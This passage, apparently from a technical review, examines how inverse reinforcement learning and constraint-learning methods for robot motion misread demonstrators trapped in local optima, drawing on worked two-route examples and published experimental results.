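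*Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) notes that gradient-based solvers remain vulnerable to this problem. Pries and colleagues put a U-shaped obstacle between the start and the goal. A local solver got stuck in the cavity and never found a collision-free path, because getting out would have temporarily raised the cost and the constraint violation. Their solver, which also adjusts the choice of regions, got round the obstacle. In another scene, they calculated the true optimum with a mixed-integer program, and only their solver matched it.

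A better solver can make the inferred cost of a trapped demonstrator less accurate, although it is clearly preferable for planning a robot's motion. An observer using a solver that starts from the demonstration learns nothing about the cup, but after switching to one that searches every route, the observer infers an aversion of at least 4.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

Maximum entropy methods compare the demonstration with a whole distribution of trajectories, so one solution per candidate cost isn't enough. When the partition function Z is too hard to calculate, an observer can estimate it from samples. Suppose he draws M trajectories from a distribution q that he knows. Then

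Z ≈ (1/M) × sum of exp(−cost) / q

where each term uses the cost of one sampled trajectory and its probability density under q. Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler picks each kind of trajectory, and the factors 1/q are known as importance weights. If only 1 sample in 100 goes to the short route, each such sample has to stand for many.

The correction makes the estimate of Z right on average, but an individual batch of samples can be badly wrong. In the two-route example, suppose the observer draws 100 samples, each with a 1% chance of lying on the short route. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. To isolate the effect, assume that he samples only the choice of route and calculates the deviations within each route exactly. If every demonstration takes the long route, his estimate of w depends on the batch:

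| Samples on the short route | Share of batches | Estimate of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.4 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.3 or less |

In the top row, the length of the long route cancels, just as it does in a local likelihood, and w comes out at its true value of 10. A single sample on the short route is enough to produce the global answer. So two observers using the same recordings, formula and program could disagree about w by a factor of six if only one of them sampled the short route, and the one who missed it would have the right answer.

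With more samples, the estimate depends less on luck. With 459 samples, the chance of missing the short route falls below 1%, so nearly every observer will get the global estimate. But if the sampler never reaches the short route, every observer will get the local estimate, however many samples they draw.

In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) wanted to avoid computing a near-optimal policy for every candidate reward, because this is rarely possible in a large space. According to *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), their method sampled uniformly. Uniform samples can land on any route, but in a space with many dimensions few of them will resemble a sensible movement.

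Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, sampled near the demonstrations instead. They present it as an advantage that their method needs demonstrations to be only locally optimal. This property comes from the choice of samples, since the same formula with samples from every route would require demonstrations to be globally optimal.

Some of these methods also leave out the importance weights, and Finn and colleagues show that this makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent and leads to poor costs. In the example, an observer who has one sample on the short route and 99 on the long one, and counts them equally, will estimate w at about 5.8, which is neither the local answer nor the global one. A larger sample won't correct this, because the estimate depends on the percentage of samples on the short route, which will still be about 1%.

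### Samples that follow the cost

The set of samples can also change as the fit progresses. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, fitted a cost to 50 noisy copies of a demonstration. They computed the best path under that cost, added it to the set and fitted again, repeating until the improvement levelled off. In their simulation, a point moved across a plane whose cost combined six random landscapes, and the learned cost improved over the iterations. They call the results preliminary.

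A method like this starts out local. If the solver returns a path on another route, that path joins the set, and from then on the fit has to account for the demonstrator not taking it. The estimate for a trapped demonstrator could therefore get worse partway through the fitting, when the solver finds the better route.

Finn and colleagues alternate between updating the cost and improving a controller that produces the samples. The controller starts either at random or as a fit to the demonstrations, then improves in small steps, using linear models of how the robot responds near its current movements. In principle, its samples eventually follow the maximum entropy distribution for the learned cost. But at each stage they form a bell curve around one path, so they cannot easily cover both sides of an obstacle at once.

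They also found that small batches made the fit unstable unless they added the demonstrations to the samples. The two-route example shows why. Suppose 20% of demonstrations pass the cup but no sample does. Lowering v makes those demonstrations more probable without changing the estimate of Z, so the fitting program will keep lowering v forever. Adding the demonstrations to the samples stops this. But if every demonstration takes the long route, the added samples do too, so they don't represent the alternative.

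On real robots, the method learned to place a plate in a dish rack in every trial, while the earlier method of Boularias and colleagues always failed. For pouring almonds into a cup, the controller produced by the training succeeded 84.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only the learned cost and optimized a new controller for it, the success rate fell to 34%. They explain that for complex skills the learned cost tends to account for the demonstrations only locally, because of where the samples came from. The pouring task did not test a choice of routes, and much of the drop may have occurred because the demonstrations covered little of the possible variation.

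Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, argue that local sampling, which uses noisy copies of a demonstration, may include too few informative alternatives, and that a trajectory missing from the samples can be more probable than the demonstration under the fitted cost. Their method takes each new sample from an optimal control solver run with the current weights. It accepts a change in the weights only if the solver's next trajectory gets closer to the demonstration in features or in cost.

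They tested it on a point moving among obstacles and compared it with two methods that begin with 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. To score each learned cost, they computed a trajectory with it and measured that trajectory under the true cost:

| Obstacles | True optimum | Solver samples | Noisy copies plus solver samples | Noisy copies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 1.803 |
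| 4 | 0.509 | 0.606 | 6.011 (missed target) | 6.389 (missed target) |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.561 | 0.578 | 6.094 (missed target) |

The middle method's failure with four obstacles shows another way to get stuck. The method put too much weight on avoiding obstacles, so every path that started behind them ended in a local minimum short of the target. The error in the cost created this minimum, which the demonstrator never faced.

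On a simulated arm with seven joints among four boxes, the new method needed only 14 samples. Some of them went straight through the boxes, which gave the method evidence about what to avoid. Noisy copies of the demonstration could not have done this. After the researchers moved the boxes and the target, the method's trajectory had twice the true cost of the optimal trajectory, although it avoided the boxes and the optimal one did not.

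Solver samples can differ more from a demonstration than noisy copies of it do, but they include only trajectories the solver finds. Mehrdad and colleagues also used the same solver to produce their demonstrations. A demonstrator and a learner that share a solver may well miss the same solutions, so these tests do not show what the method would infer from a demonstrator stuck in a local optimum that does not trap the solver.

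### Matching short stretches of a movement

A receding-horizon controller handles a long task by planning a few steps ahead, carrying out the first step and planning again. Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to infer costs. At each moment they sample many control sequences of K steps, give more weight to those with lower cost under the current cost function, and compare them with the next K steps of the demonstrations. They adjust the cost function to reduce the difference.

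The method gives up a global solution in return for speed, as its paper acknowledges. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop for 1,000 steps, and the demonstrator scored 3,222. With K = 5, the method learned quickly but stalled at about 1,100. With K = 20, it reached 3,072 in under a million simulated steps. With K = 100, it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten million simulated steps.

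In the reach round the vase, once the hand is well along the right side, no plan of a few steps can take it to the left, so the comparison is local. At the start both sides are open, but a short plan ends before the longer path accumulates any extra cost. The method can detect that the left side is shorter only if its plans are long enough to get past the vase. A larger K therefore makes the method more global, and more likely to go wrong when the demonstrator is trapped in a local optimum.

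Xu and colleagues model imperfect demonstrations as random noise added to the intended controls. They acknowledge that this is a compromise and that real human errors may have more structure. A trapped demonstrator intends every movement it makes along the long route, so this noise can't explain why it chose that route.

In a more recent version, *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) account for rewards beyond the last planned step without lengthening the plan. They add a value function that estimates those rewards, and learn it from the robot's own experience while they learn the cost. In a simulated driving task, the planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, on trips that could be 15 times as long. After training on only four demonstrations, it coped with many more unfamiliar starting positions than a method that learned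 a fixed policy.

The value function can also restore the comparison between routes. If the learner has driven both ways round an obstacle, its estimates at the fork will reflect the difference in length, even though the plan stops well short of the end. If it has driven only one way, it has little basis for estimating the other. So whether the method is global or local depends on where the learner went during training.

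The learner can also get stuck in a local optimum during training. Han and colleagues' demonstrator sometimes drove in circles near the goal instead of stopping there. A learner may first circle near its starting point, which partly matches the demonstrations, and unless it explores enough, it will never discover that it should circle near the goal.

The observer's assumption about how the demonstrator plans also matters. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) tested this on a linear system whose controller replanned at every step. A method that wrongly treated the recording as one long plan could not fit it exactly. When its inferred costs were used to predict actions at two new planning horizons, the errors were 0.33 and 0.79, compared with 0.16 and 0.38 for a method with the right assumption. With 5% noise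 in the actions, the two methods did about equally well. So when a recording is noisy, it may be hard to tell from the fit that the demonstrator plans differently from the observer's solver. Xu and colleagues raise the related concern that local optimization may tie a learned cost to the optimizer used to learn it.

### A graph of coarse paths

Byravan and colleagues tried to keep the comparison between routes while leaving the details to a local solver. They used two seven-joint robot arms and built a new graph for each start and goal. They placed 21 points along the straight line between the start and goal, scattered 210,000 random positions around those points, more widely near the middle, and connected each position to its 15 nearest neighbours.

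They deliberately built the graph without the demonstrations, because a robot in a new scene has no demonstration to build one around.

To learn the cost, they replaced each demonstration with the closest path through the graph and fitted the maximum entropy model to these paths. The partition function can include every path in a graph, so the fit didn't depend on a local solver or a sample of paths. The roughly 100 features included distances from objects, the tilt of the hand and whether the hand was above a laptop. However, the fit is global only over paths in the graph, which may not include detours far from the straight line.

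Paths through the graph are jagged, so a local optimizer then smoothed them using the learned cost. It started from the lowest-cost path and from 25 others drawn from the fitted model, and the robot followed the smoothed path with the lowest cost.

People guided the arms through three tasks: approaching an object from a specified side, carrying a can upright, and carrying a cup of water upright without passing over electronic objects. The team collected about 50 demonstrations of each from four people and kept 30% for testing:

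| Method | Points on the wrong side | Tilt of the can | Tilt of the cup | Points above electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33% | 9.4° | 7.4° | 2.1% |
| Standard planner, avoids obstacles only | 57% | 13.0° | 18.2° | 17.3% |
| Cheapest graph path, not smoothed | 45% | 10.8° | 9.9° | 11.1% |
| Smoothed from random paths | 27% | 8.9° | 5.5° | 3.1% |
| Smoothed from the cheapest graph path | 29% | 8.8° | 5.4° | 4.3% |
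| Smoothed from sampled graph paths | 25% | 8.6° | 5.3° | 1.2% |

Every test of the approach task began on the wrong side, so no method could get close to zero on that task. Smoothing made a large difference. In the cup task, it also reduced the share of each trajectory in collision, from 12.8% for the lowest-cost graph path to 4.0% for the best smoothed version.

The random starting paths did almost as well as those from the graph. Once the team had learned the cost by comparing whole paths, a local solver could usually use it to find a good motion, even from a poor start. Comparing routes seems to have mattered more for learning the cost than for using it.

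Three attempts to learn the cost without the graph, by matching the features of locally optimized motions, failed to converge. One started the optimizer from a straight line, another started it from many random paths, and the third began with the weights already learned from the graph.

The two-route example suggests one reason. Suppose 20% of demonstrations pass the cup. When v is below 4, a solver that finds the best path always passes the cup, so the observer raises v. Above 4, the solver never passes it, so the observer lowers v. No value gives 20%, so v keeps moving back and forth around 4. A model that spreads probability over many paths can match any percentage, as the maximum entropy fit on the graph does. Averaging over several random starts, as the team did, smooths the jumps but may not remove them.

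Byravan and colleagues conclude that purely local approaches have limited ability to learn complex costs, and they expect similar trouble with Levine and Koltun's Laplace method. They did not run that method, and their failed experiments are weak evidence against it because all three versions they ran solved the control problem again whenever the weights changed. A jump in the solver's path could therefore disrupt the next weight adjustment. The Laplace method never solves for a new path during fitting, so it has no such jumps.

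Their other objection also applies to the Laplace method. A local approximation needs a path to approximate around, and in a new scene the robot doesn't have one. Even with a good cost function, it must first choose which side of the obstacle to pass on.

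## What a local likelihood cannot tell

To choose a side, a robot has to know the cost of each. In the two-route example, a local likelihood estimates w correctly even when the demonstrator is trapped, but it gives no information about v, the weight on passing the coffee cup. This is because it assumes only local optimality, and many cost functions that make the same movement locally optimal can assign completely different costs to the other route.

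### Three sets of costs

Suppose an observer has one perfect recording of the long route, with x = 0, and wants to know which values of w and v could explain it. The answer depends on how good he assumes the movement is.

If an analyst assumes that the demonstrated long path is globally optimal, it must be the best path on its own route, which requires a positive w. It must also cost no more than the best short path. The long path costs 1.4w and the short one costs w + v, so v must be at least 0.4w.

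If he assumes only that it is locally optimal, he no longer compares it with the short route. The weight w must still be positive, but v can take any value.

He could also assume only that the movement is stationary, meaning the cost has zero slope there. The slope is wx, which is zero at x = 0 for every w. Even w = −3 passes this test, although it would make the recorded path the worst on its route.

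| Assumption about the movement | Costs that remain possible | Do they include a trapped demonstrator's true cost (w = 10, v = 0)? |
|---|---|---|
| Globally optimal | w > 0 and v ≥ 0.4w | No |
| Locally optimal | w > 0, any v | Yes |
| Stationary | Any w, any v | Yes |

Apart from degenerate cases, the sets are also nested in other problems, because a cost that passes a stronger test also passes the weaker ones. In problems with constraints, the KKT conditions replace the test for zero slope.

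Weakening the assumption can only add costs to the set. For a trapped demonstrator, the added costs include the true one, which the strongest assumption rules out. Suppose instead that the demonstrator compared the routes and does mind the cup, with v = 8. All three sets then contain the true cost, but an observer who knows that w is 10 can conclude that v is at least 4 only under the strongest assumption.

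The fast method of Bečanović and colleagues, which searches for the weights and the path together, imposes only the weakest of the three conditions. In practice, it has to start from a path that an ordinary solver has optimized for the first guess at the weights, which probably helps keep it near minima. Levine and Koltun's likelihood imposes the middle condition, because its curvature term excludes maxima and saddle points.

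### Weights that no recording can reveal

It takes only a few lines to prove that some weights are out of reach. In the method of Levine and Koltun, the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so at any demonstration the gradient and Hessian of the reward are

g = θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + …

H = θ₁H₁ + θ₂H₂ + …

where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of feature 1. The local likelihood depends on the weights only through g and H.

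If one feature is flat around every demonstration, so that its gradient and Hessian are zero there, its weight multiplies zero in the sums that give g and H. Changing the weight therefore doesn't change the likelihood. The log likelihoods of separate demonstrations add up, so more demonstrations of this kind don't make the weight any less uncertain.

The cup is such a feature. It equals 0 for every trajectory on the long route, including all the small deviations from the best one, so its gradient and Hessian are zero there. Here are three demonstrators with w = 10 whose recordings of the long route look exactly alike:

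| True v | Best short path costs | Best long path costs | Why the demonstrator takes the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | It is trapped |
| 8 | 18 | 14 | It prefers to avoid the cup |
| −20 | −10 | 14 | It is trapped, although it likes the cup |

A local likelihood can't rank these three explanations. Using one avoids attributing a false aversion to the first demonstrator, but for the same reason it misses the second demonstrator's real aversion.

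When features change together, a local likelihood can fail to determine their separate weights, even if none of the features is flat. Suppose people walk past a long bookcase that stands against a wall. Their distance from the wall exceeds their distance from the bookcase by the depth of the shelves, so both distances change by the same amount as people move closer or farther away. The observer can learn the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. To predict how people walk in a corridor with no bookcase, he would need to know the weight on the wall alone.

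Levine and Koltun warn that features with jumps suit their method poorly, because it learns from derivatives. The cup feature jumps only between the two routes, where nobody ever moves. An observer could replace it with a smooth feature, such as a bell-shaped penalty centred on the cup, which never goes completely flat. But at three widths from the centre, its slope is about 5% of its steepest value, and at five widths it is about 0.003%. The observer could then learn the weight in principle, but a tiny error elsewhere in the model would affect the estimate more than the cup does.

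Fitting programs usually still return a value for v. If the observer adds a penalty on large weights, such as 0.05 × v², the estimate of v is exactly zero because the likelihood doesn't depend on v. The observer could easily mistake this default for evidence that the demonstrator doesn't mind the cup. A Bayesian observer is more likely to notice the problem, because his uncertainty about v will be the same after seeing the recordings as before, if his prior beliefs about v and w were independent.

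The nonlinear version of Levine and Koltun's method also has a default reward. It learns the reward as a smooth function of the features at points along the demonstrated paths, and this function returns to zero where the features are unlike any on those paths. A place the demonstrator never visited can receive a sensible reward only if its features resemble those of places the demonstrator did visit.

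### Why demonstrations on both routes do not help

In the two-route example, the problem remains even when the demonstrator sometimes takes the short route. The cup feature equals 1 for every trajectory on that route, so it is just as flat there.

The missing information is in how often the demonstrator takes each route. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a recording splits into two factors:

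P(trajectory) = P(route) × P(deviation, given the route)

The global likelihood uses both factors. The local likelihood is exactly the second factor, so it does not depend on v, which appears only in the first. So 80 recordings of the long route and 20 of the short one give the same local likelihood as 100 of the long one if the deviations are the same.

A local likelihood can discard a lot of information. If a demonstrator does compare routes and has a v of about 5.4, it takes the long route 80% of the time. An observer who already knows w can estimate v from the share of each route in 100 movements, with a typical error of 0.25. The local likelihood does not constrain v at all. Levine and Koltun acknowledge the general point that their method "does not make use of global optimality when it is present".

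The observer could put the first factor back, but he would then be using the global likelihood. For a trapped demonstrator with the same shares, that factor produces the false aversion of 5.4 described earlier. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so no adjustment to it can keep the real aversion and discard the false one.

### The learned cost in use

Suppose a robot uses w = 10, estimated from a local likelihood, and keeps v at its default of zero. If it then searches every route for the lowest-cost path, it will take the short route past the cup, even if every demonstration took the long one.

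If the demonstrator was trapped in a local optimum, the robot's path is an improvement, because it costs 10 and the demonstrator's path costs 14. If the demonstrator instead has a real aversion that adds 8 to the cost of the robot's path, that path costs 18 under the demonstrator's own cost, 4 more than the demonstrated path. If the aversion adds 44, the robot's path costs 40 more than the demonstrated path.

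If nobody enjoys passing the cup, copying the long route wastes at most 4, because the short route can't cost less than 10. Taking the short route instead can waste any amount, because the recordings put no upper limit on v. Suppose the observer thinks the demonstrator is either trapped with v = 0 or avoiding the cup with v = 44. The short route then has the lower expected cost only if the probability of a trap is above 40/44, or about 91%. If v is 8 instead of 44, the threshold is 50%. A local likelihood doesn't supply the probability of a trap, so the observer has to get it from somewhere else.

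This problem can arise in tasks like the one Byravan and colleagues set, in which people carried a cup of water and avoided passing over a laptop. If every demonstration stays well clear of the laptop, a feature that records whether the hand is above it never changes during any of them. A locally learned cost would then give the robot no reason to avoid carrying the water straight over the laptop.

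In Levine and Koltun's navigation test, their method learned from local optima, and the resulting rewards still produced good global paths. The examples started from random positions on the plane, and the features were 25 overlapping bell curves that together covered it. With enough examples, most of the bell curves had a demonstration passing over their slopes. One demonstrator that repeats the same reach around the same vase doesn't provide that coverage, so the result may not carry over to that case.

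Researchers who study human movement could easily miss this kind of error. Bečanović and colleagues remark that researchers who recover weights with first-order methods rarely solve the control problem again with the recovered weights and compare the result with the recording. Even this check would not reveal an error in v if the solver started from the recording and stayed on the recorded route.

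### When every cheaper path must be forbidden

The choice between local and global optimality matters just as much to an observer who knows the cost and wants to learn the constraints. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) consider a robot that watches someone work safely and must infer which places are off limits. Their main idea is that if a demonstration is optimal, every lower-cost trajectory must violate a constraint, or the demonstrator would have chosen it.

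The method samples lower-cost trajectories at random. It starts from one that has a lower cost than the demonstration and meets all the known constraints, such as the start, the goal and the motor limits. It then repeatedly picks a random direction and moves a random distance, staying within the set of lower-cost trajectories. Next, it divides the space into cells and searches for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every lower-cost trajectory passes through at least one unsafe cell.

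In the two-route example, suppose the observer knows that w is 10 and that the cup doesn't matter. The demonstrator takes the best long path, which has a cost of 14. Every short path with a deviation x between about −0.89 and 0.89 has a lower cost, so the observer has to conclude that something blocks them all, which is false if the demonstrator is trapped in a local optimum.

Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrations by letting their cost exceed the optimum by a known fraction. An observer who allows 40% can no longer conclude that a path costing 10 or more is forbidden, which is just enough to avoid ruling out the short route. But, as with the limits in Kim and colleagues' method, he would have to know about the possible trap in advance, and he would learn less from demonstrators that did find the best route.

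Comparing only short stretches of a movement gives some protection against misreading a locally optimal demonstration. Any piece of an optimal trajectory is optimal between its endpoints. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses this property to sample lower-cost replacements for parts of a demonstration. Shorter replacements leave less doubt about where the forbidden area lies.

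Short stretches also make traps less harmful. When a string is pulled tight around the wrong side of the vase, the shortest path outside the vase between two nearby points on the string is the string itself. Any shorter path cuts through the vase, so the observer is right to call it forbidden. He is wrong only when a stretch is long enough for the path around the other side to be shorter.

### Learning constraints from local optimality

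*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, a later paper by the same three researchers, drops the global assumption and uses the KKT conditions. Where a taut path bends around the vase, a constraint must be pushing it outwards. If no known constraint does so, the observer can infer that an unknown obstacle touches the path at the bend.

The observer first chooses a form for the constraint, such as a box with unknown edges. A solver then looks for edges and multipliers that make every demonstration satisfy the conditions. Usually many boxes work. To test a particular point, the observer assumes it is safe and runs the solver again. If no box works under that assumption, the point is certainly forbidden. Likewise, if no box works when the point is assumed to be forbidden, it is certainly safe. If some boxes work under each assumption, the test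 can't determine whether the point is safe.

If the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and the true constraint has the assumed form, the true constraint is always among the candidates, so the method never wrongly certifies a point. A demonstrator trapped in a local optimum meets the first condition. The researchers can't guarantee correct certification when demonstrations are only approximately optimal, although in their experiments the certified areas still tended to lie inside the true ones.

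Assuming only local optimality is safer, but the observer learns less. A global optimum satisfies the KKT conditions and also implies that every lower-cost trajectory is forbidden, so assuming global optimality leaves fewer candidates. A point is certainly forbidden only if every candidate forbids it, and fewer points meet that condition when there are more candidates. The researchers use this to prove that, given suitable demonstrations and enough samples of lower-cost trajectories, an observer who assumes global optimality can identify every forbidden point he could identify by assuming local optimality.

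They illustrate the difference with paths around a box in the plane. In one arrangement, an observer who assumes global optimality can mark a solid area as forbidden, while one who assumes local optimality can't certify any area as forbidden, because the paths would be just as locally optimal if the obstacle were a line with no thickness touching each path at its midpoint. In another arrangement, the paths touch two opposite sides of the obstacle. Two separate lines would explain these paths, but if the observer knows there is a single box, the box must fill the space between the two sides, and the observer can recover it exactly under either assumption. In a third, an observer who assumes global optimality can mark safe space as forbidden, which is the error caused by a demonstrator trapped in a local optimum.

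Someone who reaches around the right side of the vase reveals the part of the surface that her hand slides along. The observer can't tell from this how far the vase extends to the left or whether there is room to pass on that side.

If the observer doesn't know the cost either, the sign of its weights can matter more than their number. The researchers compared two sets of possible costs using the demonstrations from which the method had recovered the box exactly. The first set had only two weights but allowed them to be negative, so it included a cost that rewards long paths. That cost could explain the demonstrations without a box, and the method certified nothing. The second set had 20 weights, all positive, so every cost in it penalized length, and the method recovered the whole box.

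In practice, an observer can still learn more from the local assumption, because nobody can sample every lower-cost trajectory. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* compares the two approaches on a seven-jointed robot arm serving drinks. Each method had to infer 15 numbers from five human demonstrations in virtual reality, including the edges of the bar and the distance to keep from a customer. The local method recovered the safe and unsafe areas completely. The sampling method didn't learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe, and its accuracy dropped at times because some of the lower-cost trajectories it treated as forbidden were safe. The local method also did better with a simulated quadrotor and 23 unknown numbers. In both experiments, the researchers assumed that most of the constraints were box-shaped, which helped to fill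 in the parts that the demonstrations didn't touch.

A demonstration provides this kind of evidence only where it presses against the constraint. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) therefore choose new start and goal points that should make the next demonstration touch the constraint where their estimate is least certain.

### Adding alternatives near the demonstration

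A more recent method tries to recover some of the lost information by comparing demonstrations with nearby paths that earn more reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) notes that conditions evaluated only on safe demonstrations give little information about what is forbidden elsewhere. The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to its controls and predicts the result with a learned model of the dynamics. If the altered stretch would earn more reward than the original, a neural network is trained to treat it as forbidden.

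In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden areas averaged 0.71 of the total area covered by either. The average was 0.43 for the main rival method, which also had extra data that could include violations.

Their proof that a better alternative must be forbidden assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal, which they don't expect to be exactly true in practice. Local optimality would be enough for alternatives close to the demonstration, because if a better path nearby broke no rule, the demonstration wouldn't be locally optimal.

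The proof needs the stronger assumption because it scores an altered stretch by the best possible continuation, which may follow another route. At the start of a reach around the vase, a few steps to the left followed by the best path from there would score better than a trapped demonstration and would still be an allowed alteration. Zhang and colleagues' program is less likely to make this mistake than the proof suggests. It makes random changes near the demonstration and uses the demonstrators' own returns to estimate the value of what follows. If the demonstrators all went right, those returns contain little information about the left side.

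### When local and global optima coincide

This ambiguity about routes does not arise when the problem is convex, meaning that the features and the set of permissible trajectories are convex and the weights are nonnegative. The three sets of costs are then identical.

A convex feature can still be flat at the demonstration, but this causes less trouble. In that case, the demonstration already has the lowest possible value of that feature, so raising the feature's weight can't make any other trajectory better than the demonstration. The cup feature is different because a trajectory on the other route can have more or less of it.

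In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) use the convex case to test whether a set of features can explain a movement. They consider every choice of nonnegative feature weights that sum to one. Each choice has at least one globally optimal movement, and the distance from the recording to the nearest of these movements measures how well the features can explain it. If that distance is large, no choice of weights will explain the recording well, and the observer needs different features.

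The distance is easier to interpret than the residual of the KKT conditions, because what counts as a small residual varies widely between problems, but it is hard to compute exactly. Even with convex features, the set of optimal movements can have a complicated shape, so a search for its nearest point can stop at a local optimum. Any point in the set gives an upper bound on the distance. For a lower bound, Bečanović and colleagues relax the problem into one that a solver can handle reliably, but the relaxed problem also admits some points that aren't real solutions.

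They tested this on a toy problem in which a movement is just a point in the plane and there are five quadratic features. They added noise to one point to make 100 recordings and averaged the distances:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 3.78 |
| True distance, from a fine grid and local search | 4.09 |
| Bilevel search | 4.09 |
| First-order method of Keshavarz and colleagues | 6.98 |

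If the observer could tolerate an average error of only 3, the lower bound alone would be enough to reject the features. The first-order method found movements about 70% farther away than necessary, even though the problem was convex and so had no suboptimal local minima. An observer who relied on this method might reject features that are good enough.

Measuring the distance to global optima gives the wrong diagnosis when the demonstrator is trapped in a local optimum. If effective length is the only feature in the two-route example, the only globally optimal movement is the best short path. A recording of the long route is far from that path, so the observer decides that a feature is missing. He adds a feature for the cup, finds that the distance can now drop to zero, and again wrongly concludes that the demonstrator is averse to the cup.

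Bečanović and colleagues propose extending the method to local minima, though they did not test this. Without constraints, the cost would need to have zero slope at a candidate movement and curve upwards in every direction. With constraints, the curvature condition would apply only to directions in the critical cone, which are roughly those that respect the constraints and leave the cost unchanged to first order.

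With this version, the observer would interpret a trapped demonstrator correctly, because the best long path is a local minimum of length alone and the observer would have no reason to add the cup to the cost. But the observer would also conclude that length is enough to explain a demonstrator with v = 8, which takes the long route only because of the cup.

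## Separating a trap from a preference

A demonstrator that takes the long route to avoid the coffee cup and one that never found the short route can produce identical recordings. To tell them apart, an observer has to go back to using the choice of route as evidence, while allowing that something other than cost may have determined it.

### A term for habit

Of the two factors in the likelihood, P(route) and P(path, given the route), the second already gives w = 10 for a trapped demonstrator. The first goes wrong because it depends only on how much more the long route costs, which is 0.4w − v. To allow for traps, we can add a habit term b. It stands for anything that keeps the demonstrator on the long route without making that route cheaper:

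P(long route) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.4w − v − b))

A demonstrator that chooses by cost alone has b = 0. One that has never found the short route has a very large b.

Engineers sometimes build a habit term into a robot. De Groot and colleagues designed a planner for robots moving among pedestrians. It favours the route it followed last and switches only if another is significantly better. They found that the robot navigated better this way, because noise in its measurements and predictions could otherwise make it switch routes. An observer who left b out would conclude that this robot prefers whichever side it happened to choose first.

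### Only the sum can be learned in one scene

Suppose the demonstrator takes the long route 80% of the time and the observer already knows that w is 10. Without a habit term, v had to be about 5.4 to explain this. Now only the sum v + b has to be 5.4, and every way of dividing it fits the recordings equally well:

| v | b | Best short path costs | Best long path costs | What the demonstrator is doing |
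|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 0 | 15.4 | 14 | Avoiding the cup |
| 3 | 2.4 | 13 | 14 | Trapped, although it dislikes the cup |
| 0 | 5.4 | 10 | 14 | Trapped, and indifferent to the cup |

The middle row shows that a demonstrator can have a real aversion and still be trapped. It is trapped whenever v is below 4, because the short route then costs less.

More recordings of the same scene make the sum more precise but don't help divide it. A fitting program still returns a value for each term, but the penalties on large weights determine those values. If the observer penalizes v² and b² equally, each term is half the sum, about 2.7, and the demonstrator looks trapped. If he penalizes b² nine times as heavily, v is nine tenths of the sum, about 4.8, and the demonstrator appears to prefer the long route.

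To separate the terms, the observer needs a second situation in which one term changes and the other either stays the same or changes in a known way.

### Reversing the order of trials

The obstacle experiment of Warburton and colleagues is such a situation. When the rectangle is in the centre, the routes around its two sides are equally long, so the cost of length cancels. Let v now be a person's preference for the right side and b the habit she has built up by the time the rectangle reaches the centre. Her log odds of going right are v + b if the rectangle has been moving rightwards and v − b if it has been moving leftwards. Half the sum of these log odds is v, and half their difference is b.

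Compared with the random block, the log odds of going right were 2.52 higher in the rightward order and 2.18 lower in the leftward order. If we treat the random block as evenly balanced, a learner with no habit term would infer a right-side preference of 2.52 from the rightward order alone, or a left-side preference of 2.18 from the leftward order alone. Using the fitted model's cost of length, a robot with the right-side preference would accept a path about 7% longer to stay on the right.

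With both orders, v is about 0.17 and b is 2.35. A preference of 0.17 is equivalent to less than half a percent of extra length. The two original figures each have a published margin of error of about a third, so the true value could easily be zero. But the random block may not have been evenly balanced. If people went right 60% of the time in that block, all the estimates of v would rise by about 0.4 and b would stay the same.

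This calculation assumes that habit is equally strong in both directions. If people form habits more easily on their right, part of the 0.17 is habit. Someone who slightly prefers the right will also use it more in both orders, and so form a stronger habit there. The calculation would then overstate v. An observer who has the whole sequence of choices can avoid this problem by computing the habit at each trial from the person's earlier choices, as Warburton and colleagues' model does.

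The random block separates the terms in a similar way, because the side a person used last varies from trial to trial. But an observer who pools data from several people can find a habit that none of them has. Suppose nobody in a group has a habit, but half prefer the right with log odds of 2 and half prefer the left just as strongly. If everyone passes a central obstacle twice, most of those who go right the first time will be people who prefer the right, so they will usually go right again. The pooled data would show a habit effect of about 2.65. Warburton and colleagues guarded against this by giving each participant a separate baseline, so a steady personal preference should not account for the effect of 1.51 they found.

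### Giving people more time

If a person takes the longer side because she had no time to compare, a delay before she moves should reduce b and leave v alone. The same calculation works for the two smaller experiments, each measured relative to its own random block:

| Experiment | Log odds of going right after rightward movement | After leftward movement | Estimate of v | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
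| Main experiment | 2.52 | −2.18 | 0.17 | 2.35 |
| Wait of 1.5 seconds | 0.82 | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Nothing to pick out from memory | 1.24 | −2.30 | −0.53 | 1.77 |

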